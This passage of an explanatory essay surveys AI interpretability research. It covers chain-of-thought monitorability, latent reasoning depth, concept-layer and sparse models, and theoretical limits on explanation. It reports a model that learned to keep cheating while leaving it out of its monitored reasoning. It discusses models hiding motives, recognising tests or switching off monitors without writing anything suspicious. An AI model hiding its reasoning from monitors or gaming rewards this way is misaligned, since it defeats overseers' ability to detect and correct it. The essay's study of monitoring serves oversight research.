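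Training can also reward or penalise the reasoning text itself. In early 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to keep cheating without writing that it meant to. Guan and colleagues later rewarded a small model for reasoning that made its actions hard to predict. Monitorability collapsed, mainly because the model wrote much less, and some of its chains of thought eventually consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel". When they instead penalised mentioning three topics, monitorability fell slightly on only one of the 13 evaluations. A narrow mistake in training may therefore do limited damage, but a test suite could easily miss the damage.

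Developers can apply such pressure by accident. Rewarding polished answers can affect the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has disclosed that it accidentally trained on its models' chains of thought.

OpenAI's favoured explanation for Astra is harder to act on. Its staff say the decline came mainly from greater intelligence, rather than from direct pressure on the text or a change in architecture. In November, an OpenAI study by Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues (2026), *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, linked a better ability to reason without writing the steps down to lower *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for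 chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence for the same link.

The basic aim of a language model's initial training is to lower perplexity. If lower perplexity alone lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, a developer could handle the reasoning text perfectly and still lose much of its value. Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Mowshowitz doubts that greater intelligence explains everything, because Astra's decline was much larger than earlier trends suggested. But he calls OpenAI's explanation the worst case if it is true. A company could correct a training mistake more easily than it could accept a less intelligent model.

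How much a model can control its own reasoning text also matters. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, found that models then had little control, but Astra has considerably more.

Some of the lost monitorability may be recoverable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. This is the best evidence so far that the decline needn't be permanent. But researchers had deliberately made these models harder to monitor, and nobody has shown that the method works on a model like Astra. Reasoning that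 lets a reader predict the model's answer also might not reveal the motive behind it.

### How much computation can happen between words

A different architecture could let models do extended reasoning in their activations without writing any of it as text, which is called *latent reasoning*. A model could do this by sending its final activations back to its first layer instead of turning them into a token.

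*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from Google DeepMind, offers a way to measure how much room an architecture leaves for this. *Opaque serial depth* is the longest sequence of dependent computing steps between one readable point and the next:

opaque serial depth = the largest value of Depth(f_u) over all readable outputs u

Here f_u is the computation that produces u from earlier readable outputs, and Depth counts the steps that must happen one after another. For a transformer with 60 layers that writes readable tokens, the depth is about 60, however long it reasons. If the same model fed its activations back into itself 1,000 times without writing anything, the depth would be about 60,000.

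The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, revises a whole block of text in repeated steps instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on depth at 21,235 basic operations for a similar Gemma model that writes token by token. The bound for DiffusionGemma is 608,016 (28.6 times as high) if nobody can read what passes between the steps, but only 23,571 (1.1 times as high) if people can.

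Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) counts an output as readable, roughly, if the model learned to produce it from human language and nobody has since extended it to carry anything else. This rule lets a company work out a model's opaque serial depth from its plans, before training it. But ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change the result, so the measure can't detect words that have drifted from their usual meanings. Among models with public weights, depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly.

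### Whether anyone has deployed latent reasoning

As of early December 2026, no leading developer is known to have deployed a model that does its extended reasoning in activations instead of words (nicknamed "neuralese"). OpenAI has come closest. On 1 September, *The Information* reported that GPT-6 Astra uses *recurrent depth*, in which a model processes the same text several times before producing a token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst single development for AI safety so far.

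Pachocki replied within hours that the computational depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In the 60-layer example, that would mean a depth of up to 120 layers, not 60,000. Other OpenAI employees denied that the company was using neuralese. Several critics accepted that Astra was much less extreme than they had feared, though they still worried about where the technique could lead. On this evidence, Astra can do somewhat more computation between words but still needs to write down its reasoning for long tasks.

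Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for this because it has not published the architecture. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report the depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and to let third parties verify the figures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended in its January brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning, all else being equal, but that condition will rarely hold if recurrent depth makes a model better.

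A limit on depth would rule out the most extreme designs, but models could still make better use of the depth they have, and they already seem to be doing so.

### What models can do without writing

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and others, measured this directly. It tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before they answered. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, had a time horizon of about three minutes at a 50% success rate, a threshold METR also uses.

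The horizon without written reasoning has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, it will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. An AI model estimated some of the human times, but the doubling time was similar when the researchers used only measured times. At this rate, the horizon would have grown about eightfold in the roughly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, while depth at most doubled if Pachocki is right.

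METR's horizon for software tasks, which allows written reasoning, has grown faster. Ward and colleagues use an early estimate of 182 days per doubling. At these rates, the ratio between what models can do with and without writing doubles every

1 / (1/182 − 1/373) ≈ 355 days

In a year, the horizon with writing grows fourfold and the horizon without it twofold. If the horizon with writing doubles every 131 days, METR's newer figure for models since 2023, the ratio of the two horizons doubles every 202 days. Models have therefore come to depend more on written reasoning for the hardest tasks they can do, which helps people who want to read it. But the two horizons come from different kinds of task, and the uncertainty is large. If the horizon without writing doubles every 167 days, the fast end of the interval, and the horizon with writing doubles every 182 days, the ratio is slowly shrinking.

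Astra may have interrupted the trend. A jump from six minutes to 40 is about 2.7 doublings, which would take nearly three years at the rate Ward and colleagues found. The AISI figures cover only competition maths, so they aren't directly comparable with the three minutes for GPT-5.5. Still, Astra's dependence on written reasoning fell for competition maths, unless the length of task it can do with written reasoning also rose nearly sevenfold.

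Even if the ratio rises, monitors could still miss important reasoning, because the amount of unwritten reasoning grows too. Ward and colleagues think three minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning may be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or to judge whether a situation looks like a test, though probably not to plan a long deception. With 25 minutes' worth, a model could do much more to undermine its overseers without writing anything suspicious.

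A model that has to write things down can still leave some out. Mowshowitz compares it to a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police can read. The revolutionary can still use it for train times and the price of eggs, as long as it never mentions the revolution. An agent could likewise record file names, test results and the next step of a long task but not why it wants to finish the task, so people reading its text would learn a great deal about how it did the work and very little about its motive.

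## Models trained to be understandable

Chains of thought are readable largely by luck, and ordinary training doesn't reward a network for having readable internals. Some researchers conclude that models are opaque because of how developers choose to train them. A developer could train a model so that its explanations are part of its computation, instead of training it for accuracy alone and explaining it afterwards. This is called *inherent interpretability*, and the usual objection is that it would make the model less capable.

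Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known reply to that objection in a 2019 paper. She urged people to use understandable models from the start for high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain black boxes. In one of the paper's examples, three short rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts. Rudin renewed the argument in an August 2026 interview with Scallan, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. Years earlier, she had tried to predict faults in New York's power grid with a black box, but its recommended repairs made no sense. Engineers could see what was wrong with simpler models and help correct them, and the simpler models became more accurate than the black boxes.

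Rudin attributes the success of simple models to noise in the data. Suppose the best possible model of loan applicants predicts repayment correctly 71% of the time, because repayment also depends on illnesses and job losses that applications don't mention. A few simple rules that are right 70% of the time are then nearly as good as any model can be. A lender who tests both on 1,000 past applicants can't reliably tell which is better, since chance alone typically shifts each score by about 1.4 percentage points. Rudin and collaborators have proved that simple models perform as well as complex ones on noisy data under very general conditions.

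This argument doesn't carry over well to language models. Rudin's examples are loans, crime and health care, where extra complexity soon stops helping. For years, language models have kept getting better at predicting text as they have grown, and nobody has a short set of rules that can write working software, so the extra complexity clearly does help here.

Another part of Rudin's case may also apply to language models. Many different models often fit the same data equally well, which statisticians call the *Rashomon effect*. If there are many equally good language models, some may be easier to understand than the one ordinary training produces. But the proofs about noise don't show that such models exist or how hard they would be to find, so researchers have to train models and check.

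### A layer of named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* predicts in two steps. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. One of their models identified features such as bone spurs in an X-ray of a knee, then graded the arthritis from those features alone. A doctor who disagreed about the bone spurs could correct that feature and see how the grade changed.

At Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) adapted this idea to language in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. To build a list of concepts, they split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages and had a language model tag each one with its topic, tone and purpose. This produced 14 million different tags. They grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had the model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates, which left over 33,000 concepts.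 A smaller model then labelled the roughly 11 billion passages of training text.

To check whether the concepts made sense to people, the researchers showed nine annotators the most typical words for each of 100 concepts, but not the concept's name. The annotators reported a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and judged the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, the model's names for the concepts scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, while names written by other annotators scored 3.50.

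Guide Labs puts a concept layer between the last state of the residual stream and the weights that score each possible token. The layer gives every named concept a strength between 0 and 1, multiplies the concept's own learned pattern by that strength, and adds up the results. It does the same for about 100,000 unnamed concepts, which the model forms during training to cover what the named ones miss. A remainder holds whatever is left:

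h = k + u + ε

Here h is the last state, k the sum for the named concepts, u the sum for the unnamed ones and ε the remainder. The score for a token *y* is then

score(y) = k·w + u·w + ε·w

where w is the list of output weights for that token, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results.

Suppose the model gives "Austin" a score of 10. The concept "Texas" has a strength of 0.9 and would add 5 at full strength, so it contributes 4.5. "Capital cities" contributes 2, the unnamed concepts 2.5 and the remainder 1. If someone sets "Texas" to zero and changes nothing else in the layer, the score falls by exactly 4.5. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token, so a person can read the whole list.

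Training has to make the strengths match the labels, which give the concepts in a passage but not the words that express them. The researchers therefore combine a concept's strengths at the tokens in a passage, k₁, k₂ and so on, into the probability that it occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…

Strengths of 0.5 and 0.2 at two tokens, and zero elsewhere, give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the passage has that label, training pushes the result towards 1. Training also penalises overlap between the named and unnamed concepts, and randomly drops parts of the remainder so that the model learns not to rely on it.

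### The cost in performance

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer, including both models that generate one token after another and models that fill in masked words. For each of four compute budgets, they trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest loss achievable with that budget. They conclude that interpretability raises the loss by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases.

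The results show no sign that the concept layer's penalty grows with scale. Among the models that write token by token, ten times the compute cut the loss by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. For the others, the figures were 11% and 15%. The faster improvement with the layer is probably not a real advantage, because the layer handicaps the smallest models most. It accounts for 89% of all parameters in the smallest model but about 4% in one with eight billion.

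The compute budgets for the small concept models ran only from 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 30, although the researchers describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude. The only evidence beyond that range is one model, Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters and used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of those budgets. Its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 that the researchers' preferred curve predicted from the small models. A simpler curve predicted 2.25.

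All four of the study's measures of interpretability improved with compute in both kinds of model. Steerling-8B came fairly close to most of the forecasts:

| Measure | Better if | Forecast from small models | Steerling-8B | After training to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts | lower | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
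| Share of output passing through concepts | higher | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Match between a concept's name and the words it promotes (1 to 5) | higher | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

These forecasts use compute alone. A second method also used each model's size and amount of training text. It fitted the small models better but predicted an overlap of 0.62, far below the actual 1.55.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%, a relative gap of about 11%. Steerling-8B beat two of the six, and the best scored 67.3%. The relative gap widened to 26% after training to follow instructions, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six tests and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

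It is hard to say how much of this gap comes from the concept layer, because the other models had more compute and different data. Madsen and colleagues also attribute some of Steerling's weaknesses to too little mathematics and code in its training text, and to a schedule that masked too many words. The cleanest test would be to compare Steerling with an otherwise identical model trained on the same text without the layer. They made that comparison for small models but not at eight billion parameters.

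### What passes through the concepts

Any set of patterns, even a random one, adds up exactly to the last state if a remainder makes up the difference, so the exact sum alone doesn't make the explanation informative. The remainder must also be small, and the concepts must mean what their names suggest.

The share in the table is a poor guide to this, because it counts named and unnamed concepts together. A model could score 0.88 with nearly everything passing through unnamed concepts. The measure also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 4 and the remainder adds 1. The final score is 2, and half of it comes from the remainder, but by this measure 90% passes through concepts.

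Guide Labs' own announcement, *Steerling-8B*, reports that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This suggests that most of the model's performance doesn't depend on the remainder. However, when the researchers trained a smaller model without any remainder, its accuracy on one benchmark levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, and they kept the remainder. The model may need some capacity for information that doesn't fit into concepts, at least during training.

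People have to interpret the unnamed concepts after training, much as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* shows a sample of 50 of these concepts. It also criticises methods that explain finished models, because activations can be split up in infinitely many ways and nothing shows which one is correct. That objection is weaker for patterns that the model uses to produce its output, but those patterns can still be hard to name.

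The named concepts may be misleading too. The match between names and words scored 3.77, a little below the level at which the words "mostly" fit. The same Mistral model wrote the tags and names and scored the match, so it may have failed to detect its own mistakes. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept can carry hidden information. For example, one called "sports" might also encode gender, and the sum would attribute the effect of both to sports.

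A LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable when the concepts have no real effect on its decisions. The concepts do affect the output by design, so the objection is wrong as stated. But training could still teach the network to show the expected concept names while carrying other information alongside them, much as OpenAI's model learned to leave its cheating out of its written reasoning.

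*Steering* a model means pushing it towards a concept by adding the concept's pattern to the activations. One steering experiment suggests that the names connect only loosely with the rest of the network. After the main stage of training, roughly a third of the concepts tested never became active in the concept layer, however hard the researchers pushed in the layers below. The researchers think this happened because the model had never encountered such a push. Further training that included such pushes improved the results, but steering still worked only about as well as naming the concept in the prompt had before that training.

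Below the concept layer, Steerling-8B is still an ordinary transformer, with 32 layers that all run before the concept layer does. Someone can see that "Texas" contributed 4.5 to the score for "Austin" but not how the network got from Dallas to Texas. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. By the standards set out at the start, they can describe the end of the computation and trace its last step.

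That last step may have little to do with why an agent acts as it does. The library mostly describes the subject matter of texts, and 38% of it is science. Only about eight labels concern the safety of AI behaviour. When an agent switches off a monitor, the layer might show concepts for software configuration and system logs, which would be accurate but would not reveal a motive.

Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the results. In June 2026, it launched Clarity, a product built on Steerling-8B. Guide Labs has released the models, so outsiders can test them.

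### Networks with few connections

OpenAI has tried to make the whole computation readable instead of only its last step. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

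The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task well while the rest of the network was held at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting the circuit but keeping the rest of the network ruined performance, which is good evidence that the model used the circuit.

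The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention component then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the tokens so far, so two open brackets among ten tokens give 0.2. Among 40 tokens, they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 for a single bracket among ten. From this trace, the researchers predicted a failure they had not yet seen, that the model would mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A list of concepts at the output would hardly have suggested this failure.

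But these sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of the same ability, both to train and to run. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer that trained only sparse models would be about three to five years behind its competitors in capability.

More compute alone might not be enough to make capable models understandable. Larger sparse models did better on capability and interpretability together, but Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. It took a researcher about a day to understand each of three circuits, which the team had picked because the circuits looked simple. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons. The researchers also say that capable models may do complex things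 in ways that have no simple description.

A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. This could help AI agents take over some of the manual work, though it doesn't reduce the cost of running the models.

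### What adoption would take

A frontier developer would have to choose either method before the main stage of training, when the network forms its concepts. Madsen and colleagues expect a concept layer added later to give weaker guarantees. The developer would also have to label its training text. Guide Labs labelled 1.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 on about ten times as many in 2024.

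Madsen and colleagues expect the concept layer to make up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters, and they consider an interpretable model of that class feasible. But training Steerling-8B took only 7.6 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, more than 250 times as many. Guide Labs also stopped before reinforcement learning. Even the milder training to follow instructions nearly doubled the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, so a developer would need to check that the names still fit after much heavier training. The developer would also want a concept library that covers goals and intentions as well as topics.

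Gao and colleagues, who work at a frontier developer, consider it infeasible to build its main models from sparse networks. They propose instead to train sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for the same circuits in ordinary models. They have also begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with *bridges* that translate between the activations of the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single, and the translated change made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. Training a sparse model alongside a frontier model might take a practical amount of compute if the sparse model covered only a narrow subject, such as deception.

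The concept layer would take less compute to test. Training two models the size of Steerling-8B, one with the layer and one without, would together take less than 1% of the compute estimated for GPT-4. A developer could train both on the same text and then with reinforcement learning, to measure directly how the layer affects performance and see whether the concepts keep their meaning.

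## Limits that research may not remove

A concept layer or a sparse network is worth training only if a capable model can take a form that people can follow. Several researchers have argued that it can't, at least not completely, and some offer mathematical proofs. If they are right, some opacity will remain however good the tools become, though how much depends on what each argument assumes.

### Explanations shorter than the model

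Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI system as a function f, which gives an output for every input, and an explanation as a simpler function g that imitates it. Rao measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. The Complexity Gap Theorem then states:

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

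Here c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. If g gave the right output for every input, g's program would also compute f. But g's program is shorter than the shortest program for f, so g must give the wrong output for at least one input.

Models with no short exact description are common even in a small case. If a model can receive only eight different inputs and answers yes or no to each, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models. Only 63 descriptions are five bits or shorter (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32), so at least 193 of the models have no exact description that short. Any five-bit explanation of one of those models will get at least one of its eight answers wrong.

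One wrong answer in an explanation may not matter. Suppose a model sorts the whole numbers up to a million into odd and even, but has memorised the wrong answer for 1,000 of them, scattered at random. An exact description needs the rule plus a list of exceptions, which takes about 11,400 bits. The rule alone is far shorter and is right 99.9% of the time. That is good enough for most purposes, but not if an attacker planted one of the exceptions as a backdoor. The theorem doesn't determine how many errors a short explanation must contain or where they are.

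Nor does it show that any real network is complex. A network with a billion weights that has only learned to add has a very short program. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, fill this gap by considering the world the model deals with. They prove that, apart from comparatively small terms,

surprise + length of an exact explanation ≥ complexity of the correct outputs

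The surprise is the average logarithm of the model's perplexity, or roughly how many bits its predictions lack about the correct output. The complexity is the average length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input. An exact explanation plus the missing bits would reproduce that output, so together they can't be much shorter than the shortest program.

Suppose a model is asked 10,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and no program much shorter than 10,000 bits can produce the correct list of answers. If the model knows every answer, an exact explanation of it takes about 10,000 bits. A model that guesses at random is easy to describe, but it has none of the 10,000 bits of information in the answers.

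Suzuki and Wang conclude that an AI system in a complex environment can't combine good performance with an explanation that is both readable and completely faithful. They advise giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts that matter for the application.

The proof is convincing, but much of the unavoidable length may come from the facts a model stores rather than from how it uses them. A reader can understand how an encyclopedia works without memorising the entries. Similarly, a short account of how a model finds and combines facts could be true and useful, although nobody could use it to reproduce every answer.

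The advice works best where someone knows which parts of a model's behaviour matter. A hospital could ask how a model handles drug doses and ignore how it writes poetry. Rao shows that if explanations are held to the same length and judged by their largest error, the best explanation of a model's behaviour near one input is never worse than the best explanation of its behaviour everywhere. With a general-purpose agent, though, people may not learn which inputs matter until something has gone wrong.

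Both results concern explanations that reproduce the whole model's behavior. A guarantee such as "This model never reveals the password" is much shorter, and it could be true for every input without predicting any single output. Neither theorem rules out such guarantees, even though a guarantee is the strictest of the four standards of understanding.

### The search for a circuit

A short explanation could also exist but take too long to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the work of finding circuits grows with network size. Their basic problem is to find a circuit, within a given size limit, that on its own gives the same output as the full network for one given input.

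It is easy to check a proposed circuit by running it, but finding one is *NP-complete*, which most computer scientists take to mean that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. A set of 1,000 neurons contains about 3 × 10⁴¹ groups of 20, and a computer that tested a billion groups a second would need about 10²⁵ years to try them all. The problem is still hard if the network has few layers, or if we accept a circuit that is only close to the smallest possible size.

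Other questions are easier:

| What someone wants to find | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | easy | not known |
| A working circuit with one neuron known to be essential | easy | not known |
| A working circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | harder still |

"Easy" here means that the time needed grows at a manageable rate. The difficulty roughly rises with the standard of understanding. Finding neurons that stand for something is easy, tracing a behaviour to a small circuit is hard, and checking that the circuit holds for all inputs is harder.

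A researcher can find the easy kind of circuit in the second row with few tests. If the neurons are removed one after another, in any order, a single removal must break the network at some point, because the full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't. The researcher can find such a point by testing halfway along the order, then halfway along the part that contains the break, and so on. With a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests. The circuit left just before the break works, and one of its neurons is certainly essential, but thousands of others may be useless. Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular automated method mostly finds circuits like this, which would explain why its circuits are often larger than necessary and fail on new inputs.

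These results describe the worst case. They show that no fast method would work on some networks, but the networks that developers train might not be among them. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives an example from training. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with just two hidden neurons and one output can fit a given set of examples. Developers train networks with billions of connections anyway, because they don't need perfect weights and real data are rarely as hard to fit as the worst case. Similarly, people who want to understand a behaviour don't need the smallest possible circuit.

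Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they say the evidence so far is against it. Existing methods often identify different circuits for the same behaviour. However, they wrote before OpenAI published its work on sparse networks, which have much smaller circuits. A developer can choose to train networks that are easier to search, so hardness may mainly increase the resources needed to understand a network rather than prevent understanding.

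For single inputs, researchers can also translate the search into a standard logic problem called *satisfiability*. Satisfiability is NP-complete too, but specialised programs solve many large cases quickly. Researchers can't use this method for circuits that have to work on every input.

### Processes without a shortcut

The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram doubts that a general explanation exists. A process is *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. The orbit of a single planet around a star is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position a thousand years from now without calculating its positions in between.

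*What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (Wolfram, 2024) examines what training produces in systems simple enough to draw. One is a grid of black and white cells in which each row depends on the row above, and each position follows one of two rules. To get a pattern that survived for exactly 50 steps, Wolfram changed the rule at one random position at a time and kept each change unless it made the result worse. This process succeeded repeatedly, by different routes. Wolfram could identify no mechanism in most of the solutions, which seemed to "just happen" to work.

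Wolfram compares machine learning to building a wall from stones that were lying around. If someone asks why the wall has a certain pattern, the only answer is that those were the stones available. In his view, machine learning gets its power from irreducible processes, so insisting on understandable models would mean giving up much of that power.

The experiment supports only part of this. Wolfram inferred from the solutions' complicated appearance that they were irreducible, but didn't prove it. More importantly, Wolfram easily built a simple solution by hand, by placing the second rule at a single well-chosen position. Random search usually missed this understandable solution, so at least in this case, the opacity came from the search method rather than the task. This is encouraging for people who want to train understandable models, but nobody knows whether tasks such as writing software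 also have simple solutions.

Irreducibility is also less of an obstacle to explaining an answer after the fact. A developer can run the model on any input, record every activation and trace what happened, but nobody can run it on every input in advance.

Even then, a process that is irreducible in detail can have simple properties, which Wolfram calls "pockets of computational reducibility". His *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026) gives the example of a *cellular automaton*, a row of coloured cells that a fixed rule updates at each step. This one is meant to double its input, so that *n* coloured cells eventually become 2*n*. Along the way it produces a tangled pattern, and the time it takes to settle varies irregularly. But the white edge of the pattern can only stay where it is or move inwards. It could stop for good only if the pattern inside died out, which the rule makes impossible. The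 automaton therefore always settles on the right answer, and Wolfram could show this without predicting the tangled pattern.

Wolfram has no such argument for a similar-looking automaton, though it passed every test up to an input of 100,000. Passing many tests is weak evidence by itself. One simple machine in the same essay correctly adds one to every number up to 62, then turns 63 into 72.

Irreducibility doesn't rule out guarantees, but it suggests that researchers will have to look for them one property at a time, and the properties they care about may not be among the simple ones.

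### Whether the valuable abilities are the unexplainable ones

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further than any of these authors. (LLMs are large language models.) The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that people can fully explain a language model.
2. Then some set of human-readable rules describes its behaviour on every input.
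3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an *expert system*, a program that applies rules of the form "if this, then that".
4. But history has shown that expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that the abilities language models have and expert systems lacked are exactly the ones that rules can't capture.

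The fourth step doesn't support this conclusion. Engineers wrote the rules for the expert systems of the 1980s by hand after interviewing specialists, so the failure of those systems to match today's language models shows only the limits of the rules that people managed to write down. It leaves open whether other rules, including ones that researchers might extract from a trained network, would do better.

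In one sense, a set of rules that matches a language model already exists. The weights, together with instructions for multiplying and adding them, are a finite list of exact operations that computers follow every time they run the model. If "human-readable" means only that a person can read each operation, Cheng's fourth step is false. If it means short enough for a person to grasp as a whole, the fourth step needs evidence that no list that short could match the model, and the history of expert systems doesn't provide it.

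Even if the argument worked, it would show only that people can't explain everything a model does, not that the valuable abilities are the ones they can't explain. For example, Anthropic's researchers have partly traced how a model plans a rhyme before writing the line, a useful ability that expert systems lacked.

One of Cheng's two further arguments is that skilled behaviour depends on many quantities that continuously affect one another, while language and logic deal in separate steps. The parable of Cook Ding, from the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, illustrates this. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade already is, and so on. However, physicists routinely describe systems like this with equations. Language models also run on digital computers, so even their activations take only a finite number of values.

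The other argument, that a model can't explain itself, relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns the statements of arithmetic a formal system can prove. The theorem doesn't prevent a program from containing a complete description of itself, and programmers have written programs that print their own code.

Decades of effort to write down expert knowledge as rules failed, so explanations of the same expertise in language models will probably be long. Cheng expects interpretability research to narrow "the most dangerous blind spots" but never to explain a whole model.

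### What human minds can follow

Researchers could find an exact explanation that people might still be unable to understand. Humphreys called this kind of opacity essential because it depends on the nature of the person. Mario Krenn, a physicist who uses computers to design experiments, worries that AI will produce solutions in physics that no physicist can follow.

Krenn's own experience is mixed. In 2016, Krenn and colleagues published quantum experiments designed by a program called Melvin. Some of the designs puzzled them at first, but they later worked out an underlying principle and expressed it in the mathematics of graphs, which are networks of points and lines.

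The best direct test of whether people can learn from a superhuman AI comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In a study first published in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the directions that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples and that human games didn't already seem to contain.

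They then tested these concepts on four top grandmasters. The players first solved puzzles without help. Next they saw AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles that illustrated the same concepts, without any explanation in words. Finally they solved new puzzles based on those concepts. All four scored higher on the final puzzles than on the first ones, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. Each stage had only a dozen or so puzzles, so the smallest gain was about one extra correct answer, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The researchers had also thrown out concepts that the weaker network couldn't learn. Their results show that people can pick up some superhuman knowledge, but not what share of it.

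Mathematics offers a more extreme case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, as the news site Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is 340,000 pages at 50 lines a page. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), long before anyone could have read it.

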